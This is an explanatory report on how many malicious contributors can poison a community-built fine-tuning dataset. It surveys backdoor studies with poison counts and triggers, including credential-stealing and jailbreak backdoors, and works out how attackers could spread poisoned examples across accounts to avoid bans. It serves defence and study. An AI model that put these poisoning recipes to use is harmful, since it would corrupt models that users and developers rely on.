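# How many malicious contributors a community-built fine-tuning dataset can tolerate

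## How community fine-tuning datasets are built and how they can be poisoned

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, a stage called pretraining. The model can then continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions, decline dangerous requests or stay polite. Developers teach it these habits through fine-tuning, which is further training on a far smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. People have to write or judge many of these examples, and good ones are expensive, so some projects ask volunteers, hire crowd workers, or keep what users type into a free chatbot. The dataset's maintainer, the person or team that runs it, often knows very little about the contributors.

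Instruction data, one of the two main forms of fine-tuning data, pair a prompt with an answer for the model to imitate. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on conversations written by volunteers. They trained only on the assistant's replies, so the models learned to predict each reply with the prompt as context. Someone who writes both halves of an example therefore chooses a condition and the text that should follow it, so the format works as well for a malicious contributor as for an honest one.

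Preference data record a vote between two answers to the same prompt. The usual method trains a separate reward model, which gives every answer a score r. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, training minimises

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity is small when the preferred answer outscores the other by a wide margin. The language model then produces answers of its own, and further training reinforces the ones that score well. A dishonest vote supplies no text to imitate. It changes what counts as a good answer.

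Fine-tuning data rarely come only from the community. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes instruction sets that developers build by applying templates to existing benchmarks, and a growing number that other models generate. Still, ordinary users supply a lot of data. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) lists one public collection of a million conversations from 210,000 users, and another, WildChat, with about 3.2 million conversations after a toxicity filter.

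### From submission to training

OpenAssistant is the best documented volunteer project. More than 13,500 people produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages, along with 461,292 quality ratings. Its pipeline shows where malicious contributors, who submit data chosen to corrupt the model, can interfere.

Suppose a volunteer submits a question about treating a burn. A lottery decides which new prompts go forward, and if this one is chosen, three other users review it. Another user then writes a reply as the assistant. Three users review the reply too, marking spam and guideline breaches and rating its quality. The acceptance threshold was 0.6 in the settings Kilcher and colleagues published; if it applies to the share of favourable reviews, two out of three are enough. When several replies to the question have passed, at least three users rank them. To merge the rankings, the software counts how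 many people put each reply above each of the others. It locks in the strongest majorities first and skips any that would contradict those already locked in.

A malicious contributor can write a question, a reply, or a review that approves an accomplice's reply. One of the OpenAssistant models was trained only on the top-ranked threads, so the people who ranked replies also decided which replies that model imitated. Contributors could also remove replies by flagging them, because the software deleted any reply that collected more than four flags, whether or not the flags were honest.

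Moderators could delete a single message or everything a user had written, and they had a private "Trollboard" that sorted users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes they had received. In a sample of 74,781 messages, review and moderation had removed 3,422 (4.6 per cent), and an automatic classifier rated the removed messages as more toxic on average than those that stayed. This is decent evidence that the process caught offensive text, but little evidence that it would catch a contributor who writes pleasant, competent answers for a bad purpose. Such a person would never appear on the Trollboard and might rank well on the public leaderboard.

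After a dataset is released, whoever trains on it decides whether to mix it with other data. For one model, the OpenAssistant team combined about 30,000 examples from its own collection with about 58,000 from other datasets. Such mixing lowers the poison share (the fraction of training examples that are poisoned) but doesn't change the poison count.

### Three other projects and their review rules

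Super-NaturalInstructions had far fewer contributors and far stricter review. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) report that 88 people contributed 1,616 tasks with about five million instances. The contributors were practitioners who answered a public call or students working on a class project. Each submitted whole tasks through GitHub, where an automatic test checked the format and looked for faults such as duplicate instances. One or two expert peers then reviewed the task with the contributor, typically in four to six rounds over several days. Finally, crowd workers commented on the English tasks.

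The peers gave each task a lot of attention, but mostly to its instruction. Wang and colleagues asked them to verify that the instruction was clear, fluent and sufficient for solving the task, and the average task also had 3,106 instances. The five million instances average roughly 57,000 for each of the 88 contributors. Even with the cap of 6,500 instances per task, a single trusted person could supply more data than many community datasets contain.

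Aya, a multilingual project led by the research group Cohere For AI, took nearly the opposite approach. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus et al., 2024) reports 2,997 registered users in 119 countries and 204,114 examples in 65 languages. Users signed in with a Discord or Google account, wrote prompts and answers, edited existing ones and rated one another's work. The ratings fed a quality score on the leaderboard but did not determine what went into the dataset. The release includes every original contribution in languages with at least 50 of them, plus edits that changed at least five characters. When a user corrected a bad answer, the corrected version was therefore added and the bad one stayed in the dataset.

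Singh and colleagues mention one contributor with 3,684 submissions that had no instruction in the prompt. Nothing suggests malice, but the case shows how much unsuitable material one person can enter when peer review serves mainly to encourage contributors.

The French government's compar:IA collects preference data and asks for less identification than any of these. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes between October 2024 and 7 February 2026. It had more than 300,000 unique visitors, but the number who voted is unknown because visitors need no account and the site keeps only short-term session identifiers. Before publication, a language model screens every conversation for personal data, and the project drops about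 5 per cent of them. This screening does not check whether votes were sincere.

Termignon and colleagues did not require accounts because they wanted members of the general public to take part, and an account is a barrier. Without accounts, however, the dataset lacks provenance, the record of which contributor supplied which example. A maintainer therefore cannot tell a thousand voters from one person voting a thousand times, the simplest form of a Sybil attack.

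People train models on such votes. In a survey of those who had requested access to the compar:IA data, about a third of the 25 respondents listed model training as their use. *mR3* (2025), which presents reward models for many languages, took part of its training data from a public release of about 140,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a larger site that works the same way.

### What an attacker may want

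Reviewers in these projects looked mostly for spam, abuse and poor work, which some attackers would produce but others would deliberately avoid. The number of attackers a dataset can tolerate depends a good deal on their goals.

An attacker may try to make the model worse at nearly everything, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls availability poisoning. The simplest version, submitting examples with wrong labels, may require a large percentage of the data because honest examples counteract the mislabeled ones. The damage also shows up in ordinary performance measures. The dataset's tolerance for this kind of attack is the largest share of malicious data that keeps the drop in quality within a limit the maintainer chooses.

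Other attackers want to change the model's opinions, or what it refuses to do, without affecting its general competence. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, point out that activists, companies and politicians all have reasons to promote certain views through the data they provide. The harm is hard to measure because a disputed question has no agreed answer to compare against. Suppose 4 per cent of contributors hold an unpopular view and the model's answers move slightly towards it. If they are sincere, the dataset is working as intended, but a coordinated campaign could submit the same text. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that a maintainer who discards such data as an outlier may be silencing a minority. It makes sense to limit how far any group can move the model beyond what the group's size warrants. Changes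 in refusals are easier to judge because the maintainer can list requests the model should decline. Tolerance then means the largest acceptable rise in the share of those requests it answers.

A backdoor is an unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Instructions as Backdoors*, tested how well attackers can plant backdoors through crowdsourced instructions. They replaced the instructions on a small portion of the training examples but left the texts and their correct labels unchanged, so that a human inspector would struggle to spot the poisoned examples. On a set of film reviews, the poisoned model classified ordinary inputs with 95.6 per cent accuracy, the same as a clean model. The attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model shows the unwanted behaviour (here,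 giving the attacker's chosen answer), was 99 per cent.

The trigger can be an everyday name. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that struggles to summarise, edit or translate any text mentioning Joe Biden. They needed as few as 100 poisoned examples to attach effects of this kind to a phrase. If honest contributors seldom use the trigger, their data does little to counteract the poisoned examples. In that case, average quality can't be used to measure tolerance. Tolerance should instead be measured as the largest number of malicious contributors at which the attack success rate stays about where it would be in a clean model, though a maintainer who does not know the trigger cannot measure that rate directly.

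### From Byzantine generals to data contributors

Computer scientists had terms for hostile participants long before anyone fine-tuned a language model. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) used a story about generals to ask how a computer system can keep working when some of its parts send conflicting information to the others.

In the Byzantine generals problem, described by Lamport and colleagues, several generals surround a city and must agree on a plan, communicating only by messenger. Loyal generals follow the agreed procedure, but traitors "may do anything they wish". Suppose there are three generals, a commander and two lieutenants. One lieutenant receives an order to attack, then hears from the other that the commander said to retreat. He can't tell whether the commander or the other lieutenant is lying, and no rule for choosing is right in both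 cases. In general, more than two thirds of the generals must be loyal if they use ordinary messages. If nobody can forge or alter a message, a solution exists for any number of traitors.

The two-thirds figure does not apply to datasets, because it depends on a traitor being able to tell different generals different things, whereas a dataset has one maintainer who receives one copy of each submission. As with the generals, a procedure for datasets has to work whatever the traitors do, so nobody needs to guess their plan. Datasets also need the basic version's assumption that the receiver of a message knows who sent it, which cannot be guaranteed on a site without accounts. Lamport and colleagues observe that under majority voting a few traitors can change the outcome only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, which fits disputed opinions in a fine-tuning dataset fairly well.

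*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) considers traitors among the machines that train a model. A central server sends the current model to many worker machines. Each worker uses its own data to calculate a gradient, which is a proposed change to the model's parameters to reduce the error. The server averages the gradients, updates the model and starts the next round. A Byzantine worker can send any gradient, knows the server's rule for combining gradients and what the other workers sent, and can collude with other Byzantine workers.

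A single malicious worker can control a plain average of the workers' proposals. Suppose nine honest workers each propose a change of +1 to a parameter, and the tenth wants the average to be −5. The tenth worker sends −59, because (9 − 59) / 10 = −5. Blanchard and colleagues prove that one worker has the same control over any fixed weighted sum of the proposals in which every worker has a nonzero weight.

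Grouping the dataset by author lets us treat a malicious contributor like a faulty machine in distributed training. Each person's examples correspond to one worker's data, and the gradient computed from them corresponds to that worker's message. The analogy is imperfect because a volunteer can't send an arbitrary gradient. The maintainer computes it honestly from text that the volunteer wrote and reviewers accepted.

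Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that, in some systems, limiting contributors to submitting data rather than gradients does not weaken an attacker. By submitting false data, the attacker can get as close as desired to any final model they could reach by sending a steady stream of false gradients that settles down over time. The proof assumes convex losses, where any local low point is also the lowest point overall, and a system that fits a separate model to each user alongside the shared one. Ordinary fine-tuning of a language model meets neither condition. The proof also lets the attacker submit as much data as needed, which review and quotas would prevent. The Byzantine contributor, who can send anything, is therefore best read as a worst case. A guarantee that holds against such a contributor also covers someone who can only send text, but an attack that works with arbitrary gradients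 may be out of a volunteer's reach.

### An example dataset

Real projects differ too much in size and rules for their numbers to be compared directly, so this report uses an invented dataset as an example. Its 1,000 contributors have supplied 50,000 accepted examples, an average of 50 each, and the busiest contributor supplied 2,500. The average of 50 falls between the averages for two real projects, OpenAssistant (about 11 messages per volunteer) and Aya (68 examples per registered user).

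A contributor's data share is the fraction of all accepted examples that comes from that person or group. In the example dataset, the average contributor has a data share of 0.1 per cent and the busiest has 5 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning gives every example the same weight regardless of who wrote it, so the busiest contributor has fifty times as many chances to influence the model as the average one. Ten malicious contributors are 1 per cent of the people in this dataset. If all ten are average, they wrote 500 examples, which is also 1 per cent of the total. If one of them is the busiest contributor and the other nine are average, they wrote about 2,950, or nearly 6 per cent.

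## How many poisoned examples change a fine-tuned model

Ten malicious contributors could put 500 poisoned examples into the example dataset, or nearly 3,000 if the busiest contributor is one of them. The harm depends on how many poisoned examples a model needs to learn a behaviour, and on whether honest data dilute their effect. If the harm depends on the share of examples that are poisoned, a maintainer can defend the dataset by enlarging it, since 500 poisoned examples are 1 per cent of 50,000 but only 0.1 per cent of 500,000. If it depends on the number of poisoned examples instead, enlarging the dataset gives no protection and may even help attackers by giving them more opportunities to submit.

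For backdoors, the evidence suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset, at least when the behaviour is simple. But no single number works as a threshold, because some attacks succeeded with two examples and others did poorly with more than 5,000.

### The experiments of 2023

The figure of 100 poisoned examples comes from Wan and colleagues. They trained T5 models, an older family from Google, on ten datasets of about 500 examples each and inserted between 20 and 400 poisoned examples into five of them. The poisoned examples were negative texts that contained the trigger, the name James Bond, and were labelled "positive". The larger models misclassified nearly all negative texts that mentioned Bond, even in thirteen tasks that were not in the training data. A hundred examples were about 2 per cent of the training set, and the models were trained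 on the whole set ten times.

Xu and colleagues poisoned as little as 1 per cent of the training data and found that the attack's success depended heavily on the trigger. Replacing one word of an instruction with a synonym gave an average attack success rate of 12 per cent across four datasets, compared with 95 per cent for replacing the entire instruction with a plausible one written by ChatGPT.

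Neither experiment can separate count from share. When the size of the training set stays the same, every added poisoned example raises both.

### Count against share

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the data, first in pretraining. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and mostly gave larger models proportionally more text. A few documents contained a trigger followed by gibberish. With 250 of these, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had read more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training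 text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to a community dataset. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that already refuses harmful requests, to comply when three made-up words followed the request. Each training set also contained ordinary instructions, plus one refusal of a harmful request for every poisoned example. In one test, 100 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 produced a model that complied with 96 per cent of harmful requests containing the trigger and refused all of those without it. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success rate for a given number of poisoned examples.

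Souly and colleagues summarised the Llama results in an equation,

ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β),

where ASR is the attack success rate, n the size of the training set and β the poison count. Solving it for a success rate of 80 per cent gives about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. At the size of the example dataset the answer is 33, less than 0.07 per cent of the data.

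These counts are less exact than they look. The team also trained GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch from English to German after a trigger. The equation for that experiment implies an 80 per cent success rate at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, but reaching that rate in the actual runs took between 50 and 90. The equations support the claim that dataset size has little effect better than they support any particular count.

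A much simpler model shows why clean data might do so little. Wan and colleagues considered a classifier that gives every word or phrase a weight w, multiplies it by the number of times x the phrase occurs in a text, and adds up the results. A high total means "positive". For a training example with the label "positive", the slope of the error L with respect to the trigger's weight is

∂L/∂w_T = −x_T / (1 + e^(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)).

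Training changes the weight in proportion to this slope. If a text does not contain the trigger, x_T is zero, so the slope is zero and the weight does not change, even if the text is labeled "negative". A million clean examples without the trigger would therefore not undo the poisoning. A language model has no separate weight for each phrase, so clean data can change what it has learned about the trigger, but apparently not by much.

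The argument fails if honest contributors also use the trigger, because their examples then push the weight back. Souly and colleagues used invented words as triggers, which no honest contributor would write. If the trigger is a politician's name, the number of poisoned examples needed probably rises with the number of honest examples that mention the politician.

The order of the training examples also matters. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples first and followed them with 100,000 clean ones, the attack's success rate dropped almost to zero. This helps little in practice, because developers normally shuffle their data and do not know which examples to put first.

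### A more complicated behaviour needs more examples

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder behavior than switching languages. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, acted as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The model was trained to add a second command that stole the user's credentials whenever the date in its instructions fell in 2026. The attacker in this study publishes the finished model and controls all of its training, which no volunteer does. Only the sweep of 161 training runs applies to community data, because it used ordinary fine-tuning and varied only the numbers of poisoned and clean examples and the random seed.

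Pallakonda and colleagues varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean examples from 795 to 3,181. They considered the backdoor installed if its success rate reached 90 per cent. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that rate, even when close to half the data was poisoned. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The poisoned share of the data was a poor predictor of success, since 22 of 48 runs succeeded with a share between 25 and 35 per cent, but only 6 of 17 with a share between 35 and 45 per cent.

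Pallakonda and colleagues show that a high share of poisoned examples cannot make up for a low count, but not that a sufficient count works at a low share. They used at most 3,181 clean examples, so any run with 750 poisoned ones had a share of at least 19 per cent. Their conclusion that a bigger clean dataset does not protect against a fixed number of poisoned examples is therefore only partly supported. Whether 1,000 poisoned examples would install this backdoor among 49,000 clean ones remains untested. Souly and colleagues did test shares well below 1 per cent, but with simpler behaviours.

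The same number of poisoned examples can also produce very different results by chance. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates between 23 and 99.7 per cent. Their final training losses were almost identical, so a developer could not have used them to tell the runs apart.

### Why there is no single threshold

In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) kept the number of poisoned examples fixed and changed only which examples were poisoned. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to react to a trigger by refusing a harmless request, printing a destructive command or agreeing to a harmful request. Success rates ranged from 3 to 80 per cent depending on the set of examples. In a small version of the refusal attack, random sets of four examples averaged 4 per cent, while a search that learned to predict which sets would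 work found one that reached 72 per cent.

The examples in a set affect one another, so their effects do not simply add up. When Muhamed and colleagues built a refusal set by adding the most useful remaining example at each step, the success rate was 0 per cent with two examples, 33 per cent with three and 76 per cent with four. Using four copies of the best single example instead achieved nothing.

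Two to nine poisoned examples were enough here, compared with hundreds in other studies, but the training was unusual. There were only 100 to 1,000 clean examples, and the model went through the data 50 to 100 times. At 100 passes, nine poisoned examples amount to 900 exposures. The search for these examples took about 1,500 training runs, more than most volunteers could run. However, searching on small training sets also found examples that worked well on somewhat larger ones, so an attacker could do part of the search with less compute.

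One result from the same study complicates the case that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset. Muhamed and colleagues doubled the clean data and left the selected poisoned examples unchanged. When they computed every update from the whole dataset, the attack's success rate fell to zero. With the small random batches that developers normally use, some runs still reached 71 per cent. Extra clean data may therefore defeat an attack that only just works, though not reliably.

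*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly wide spread. In one task, a three-billion-parameter model learned from 10,000 short texts to recognise their sentiment, and the attack made it call anything about AI negative. With 100 poisoned texts in an independent training set, the attack succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time. When the training set was made by repeating or paraphrasing a smaller benchmark, 200 poisoned texts succeeded less than 8 per cent of the time. With plain repetition, those 200 were 50 texts, each appearing four times. Wu and colleagues suspect that the smaller benchmark covered too narrow a range of AI topics for the model to generalise.

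Wu and colleagues got different results on their other tasks. On multiple-choice questions, results with 200 poisoned examples ranged from 56 to more than 92 per cent, depending on how the benchmark's questions had entered the training set. The attack also made the model refuse harmless questions about sensitive subjects, and 133 poisoned examples were enough to have a substantial effect in every scenario. Each configuration was run only once, so some of the spread may be due to chance.

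The variety of the poisoned examples seems to matter in both studies. An attacker who submits the same idea repeatedly has less effect per example than one who covers a topic broadly, so a count of near-identical submissions overstates the danger.

Training settings also change how many poisoned examples an attack needs. In one set of GPT-3.5-turbo runs, Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the model, to a sixteenth of its highest value. The number of poisoned examples needed for 80 per cent success rose from 20 to 90. The maintainer of a public dataset can't control these settings, because whoever trains on the data chooses the learning rate and the number of passes.

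### When 5,000 poisoned examples were not enough

One result fits poorly with the results above. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) tried to make Qwen3-8B rude whenever a trigger appeared. They poisoned 10 per cent of Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 instructions with machine-written answers, and trained the model on each of the roughly 5,200 poisoned examples three times. They still judged the attack weak for most triggers and poisoned 20 per cent in their main experiments.

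Only two of the four triggers did badly, so "most" is an overstatement. A rare two-letter token succeeded 12.8 per cent of the time, and rewriting the request in the style of GPT-4o succeeded 11.5 per cent of the time. An inserted sentence about a film reached 64 per cent, and an unusual sentence structure reached 70 per cent. Even so, these rates are low for 5,200 examples, given that Souly and colleagues needed fewer than 100.

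The difference in learning rates probably explains only part of the gap. Kim and Lee's rate was a tenth of the one Souly and colleagues used for Llama. In the GPT-3.5-turbo runs, a sixteenfold reduction raised the required number of poisoned examples only four and a half times. If the same pattern holds here, a tenfold reduction would account for a factor of three or four, far less than the gap.

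Kim and Lee think Qwen3-8B was harder to change because it had been pretrained on so much text, about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). In their main experiments, Llama2-7B, which had been pretrained on about 2 trillion, was easier to poison with most triggers. But Muhamed and colleagues needed only two carefully chosen shopping sessions to make Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from the same family as Qwen3-8B, buy the attacker's product in 91 per cent of tests. They trained it for 30 passes, but the result shows that heavy pretraining doesn't prevent poisoning by itself.

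The trigger is the best-supported explanation. Kim and Lee tested four triggers with the same model, learning rate and poison share, so none of those three factors can explain why the results ranged from 12 to 70 per cent. The two triggers that did worst in that test also did worst when the attack made Qwen3-8B refuse requests, with the poison share at 20 per cent. Kim and Lee argue that a model can detect a whole sentence or an odd structure more easily than one short token or a subtle change of style. Souly and colleagues used three conspicuous invented words.

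That still leaves part of the gap unexplained, since even the best trigger reached only 70 per cent. The behaviour may also matter, because a rude answer has to keep its correct content while changing its tone, and a language model then judges whether the tone is offensive. Settling the disagreement would require repeating one of these experiments with the other's trigger, behaviour and learning rate, changed one at a time, and nobody has done this. The disagreement does not support the idea of a safe share, however, because Kim and Lee never changed the size of the dataset. Their results are as compatible with an attack needing a high count of poisoned examples as with it needing a high share.

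### Larger models offer no protection

Most of the evidence suggests that larger models are at least as easy to corrupt as smaller ones. With 100 poisoned examples, Wan and colleagues' three-billion-parameter model misread more than twice as many texts as their 770-million-parameter one. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, the same 250 documents worked at every size, even though larger models had more clean text to dilute them. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) also concluded in *Data Poisoning in LLMs* that larger models are more susceptible.

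Kim and Lee's results on model size are mixed. When the attack trained the models to refuse requests, the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 was more vulnerable to all four triggers than the 1.7-billion-parameter version, but when it trained them to be rude, the smaller model was more vulnerable to two of the four.

At the top of the size range, Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.5 on 200 clean examples and two poisoned ones. The attack succeeded 72 per cent of the time with the best pair they found, and 16 per cent of the time on average with random pairs. A community dataset may therefore be large enough to corrupt a newer model even if it was too small to corrupt an older one.

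### Poisoned votes

Poisoned votes between two answers appear to be less effective than poisoned written examples. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) attacked the usual process, which uses a separate reward model. They had to poison about 5 per cent of the preference data for the backdoor to pass from the reward model into the language model. That would be 2,500 votes in a dataset of 50,000.

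Wu and colleagues tested a newer method, direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In 10 per cent of the pairs, the preferred answer was hostile to AI and the rejected answer gave similar information without the hostility. After training, the share of answers about AI that expressed hostility rose from 1 per cent to 30 per cent in one model and from 1 per cent to 7 per cent in another.

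The models had learned the votes almost perfectly. Wu and colleagues measured this with the margin

m(x) = log p(preferred answer | x) − log p(rejected answer | x),

which is positive when the model considers the preferred answer more likely. For the first model, the proportion of poisoned pairs with a positive margin rose from 6.5 to 98.7 per cent, and for the second from 1.3 to 99.6 per cent. But a positive margin says only which of two particular answers is likelier. Suppose the log-probabilities start at −200 for the preferred answer and −190 for the rejected one, and training changes them to −198 and −210. The margin has gone from −10 to +12, yet the preferred answer is still extremely unlikely, and the model will probably write something else entirely.

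The attacker in this experiment wrote both answers. Voters on a site such as compar:IA have even less control because they don't write the answers, though one person can easily cast many votes there.

The evidence is thin because Wu and colleagues tested only one poison share, and neither experiment varied the amount of clean preference data while holding the poison count fixed. As with written examples, the number of poisoned votes may matter more than their share, with a higher number needed, but nobody has shown this. Several per cent is the best available guide for preference data, but it is not a reason for the maintainer of a small collection to feel safe.

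### Harm without a trigger

For attacks on how the model answers ordinary questions, the ratio of poisoned to honest examples should matter, because honest examples counteract these attacks. The argument that the number of poisoned examples matters, rather than their share of the dataset, does not apply here.

An idealised case makes this precise. Suppose a fraction p of the training examples on some question give answer A and the rest give answer B. If the model assigns probability q to answer A, its average error is

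−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

which is smallest when q = p. A model that fits the data perfectly therefore gives answer A exactly as often as contributors did. The relevant share is the share of examples *about that question*. In the example dataset, 100 coordinated answers are 0.2 per cent of the total, but if honest contributors wrote only 100 answers on the same question, the campaign supplies half. Obscure topics are the easiest to capture.

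The sweep by Pallakonda and colleagues gives some experimental support for the difference between harm with and without a trigger. Whether their backdoor worked depended on the number of poisoned examples, and clean data could not remove it. However, the balance between poisoned and clean examples determined whether the backdoor stayed hidden, affecting only requests that contained the trigger. Of the 36 successful runs in which poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 produced models that misbehaved on at most 2 per cent of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 did.

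General quality also suffers mainly when a large share of the data is poisoned. Kim and Lee's clean model followed 90 per cent of instructions correctly. Accuracy on ordinary requests fell to between 79 and 88 per cent with 10 per cent of the data poisoned, and to between 62 and 74 per cent with 30 per cent poisoned.

Narrow training can have broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to roughly a fifth of a set of selected questions unrelated to code. A maintainer who tests the model only on the subject of the suspicious examples could therefore miss the harm. Every example in that training set was flawed, so the result doesn't show how many flawed examples would be needed among 50,000 honest ones.

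### A working range of 100 to 1,000 examples

The experiments differ in nearly every respect, but the main results for written examples can be set side by side.

| Experiment | Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Passes through the data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muhamed and colleagues, three attacks on Llama-3-8B | 2–9 | 100–1,000 | 50–100 | 3–80% |
| Souly and colleagues, switch to German | 50–90 | about 1,000–100,000 | 1 | above 80% |
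| Wu and colleagues, sentiment, independent data | 100 | 9,900 | 2 | at least 99% |
| Wu and colleagues, sentiment, reused benchmark | 200 | 9,800 | 2 | below 8% |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, added command | from about 1,000 | 795–3,181 | 2 | often 90% or more |
| Kim and Lee, rude answers | about 5,200 | about 46,800 | 3 | 12–70% |

A reasonable estimate is that planting a backdoor takes 100 to 1,000 poisoned examples, or 0.2 to 2 per cent of the example dataset. The lower end of the range suits a simple behaviour with a conspicuous trigger, and the upper end suits a more complicated behaviour. This estimate is a judgement based on a handful of studies, most of them on models with fewer than ten billion parameters. Several attacks succeeded below the range, and Kim and Lee's weaker triggers failed far above it.

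A maintainer should plan around the lower end, because the attacker chooses the trigger and the behaviour and will presumably choose ones that work. Researchers' cut-offs for a successful attack are also stricter than a maintainer would want. Pallakonda and colleagues counted a backdoor as installed only once its success rate reached 90 per cent, but a model that leaks credentials a quarter of the time is already unusable.

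The range applies to each backdoor separately. If the threshold is 100, two attackers who submit 60 examples each cross it only if they cooperate on one trigger. The range also counts only the poisoned examples that reach training, after any review. A random tenth of the example dataset would contain, on average, 50 of the 500 poisoned examples. That is below the range even though the poisoned share is unchanged, so using less of an untrusted dataset may protect a model better than adding clean data to it.

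## How many contributors it takes to supply those examples

A maintainer can limit what each account submits, but usually has no idea how many poisoned examples the dataset already contains. It is therefore useful to convert poison counts into accounts:

accounts needed = K / (c × (1 − d)), rounded up.

K is the number of poisoned examples needed to do harm. In the experiments, K was roughly 100 to 1,000 for a backdoor. The project accepts c examples from each malicious account, and checks remove a share d of the poisoned ones before training.

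If the example dataset has no such checks and each attacker gets 100 examples accepted, one account is enough for K = 100 and ten for K = 1,000. That is 0.1 to 1 per cent of the contributors. If each account submits only the average of 50 examples, attackers need 2 to 20 accounts. The busiest contributor, with 2,500 examples, could supply enough for either value of K alone.

| Examples per account (c) | Share removed by checks (d) | Accounts for K = 100 | Accounts for K = 1,000 |
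|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 2,500 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 90% | 20 | 200 |
| 100 | 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 2,500 | 90% | 1 | 4 |

The dataset can tolerate one malicious account fewer than the table gives, so where the table says 1, it can tolerate none.

The 90 per cent removal rate is an assumption, and the number of accounts an attacker needs depends heavily on it. Checks that remove half the poisoned examples only double that number, while checks that remove 90 per cent multiply it by ten and checks that remove 95 per cent multiply it by twenty. Even so, checks would have to remove more than 96 per cent of the busiest contributor's poisoned examples to leave fewer than 100.

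The formula leaves out bans. Kilcher and colleagues report that OpenAssistant banned users who posted answers generated by ChatGPT and deleted their contributions, so one detection could remove everything an account had submitted. Suppose each poisoned example has a 10 per cent chance of being caught, and a single catch removes all of the account's contributions. An account with 50 poisoned examples then has about a 0.5 per cent chance of surviving (0.9^50). The attacker does best with about ten examples per account, of which 3.5 survive on average (10 × 0.9^10). Getting 100 examples into training then takes about 29 accounts, compared with 3 under the formula.

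That calculation assumes each example has an independent chance of detection, which is too optimistic. A reviewer who misses one well-written poisoned example will probably miss the next one written the same way, and then the threat of a ban adds little protection.

The formula also counts accounts, not people. One person may hold all ten, or return under a new name after a ban, so the protection depends on how hard it is to get an extra account. The formula treats all poisoned examples as equally potent, but Muhamed and colleagues found that a few well-chosen examples can do more than many random ones, so K is smaller for a skilled attacker. An attacker who mixes in honest examples to look respectable has a smaller c, at least if the project limits submissions.

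### A few people supply much of the data

The row for 50 examples per account describes an average contributor, but in most projects the heaviest contributors supply far more than the average. Kilcher and colleagues write that a small number of "power users" contributed a significant proportion of OpenAssistant. Hugging Face's *FineWeb-C* (2025) gives enough figures to measure the skew in another volunteer project, in which 465 contributors made 58,185 ratings of the educational quality of web pages. The busiest person supplied 4,614 of them, or 7.9 per cent. The published counts imply that the top 1 per cent of contributors, about five people, supplied between 18 and 22 per cent of the ratings, and that the top 10 per cent supplied at least half.

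In the same project, 97 people each supplied at least 100 ratings. If the ratings had been written examples, a fifth of all contributors could each have reached K = 100 alone.

Volunteers who write text can contribute just as unevenly. On X, formerly Twitter, users write "Community Notes" that add context to misleading posts. According to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025), the top 1 per cent of authors have written 36 per cent of the notes rated helpful since 2024.

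Paying contributors does not remove the skew, because projects often pick a few good workers and have them write a lot. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examines three crowdsourced datasets that recorded who wrote each example. The task in one of them, MNLI, is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the other two contain multiple-choice questions.

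| Dataset | Contributors | Share of the busiest | Share of the busiest five |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-C | 465 | 7.9% | 18–22% |
| MNLI | 380 | 9.6% | 22% |
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 24% | 53% |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 17% | 70% |

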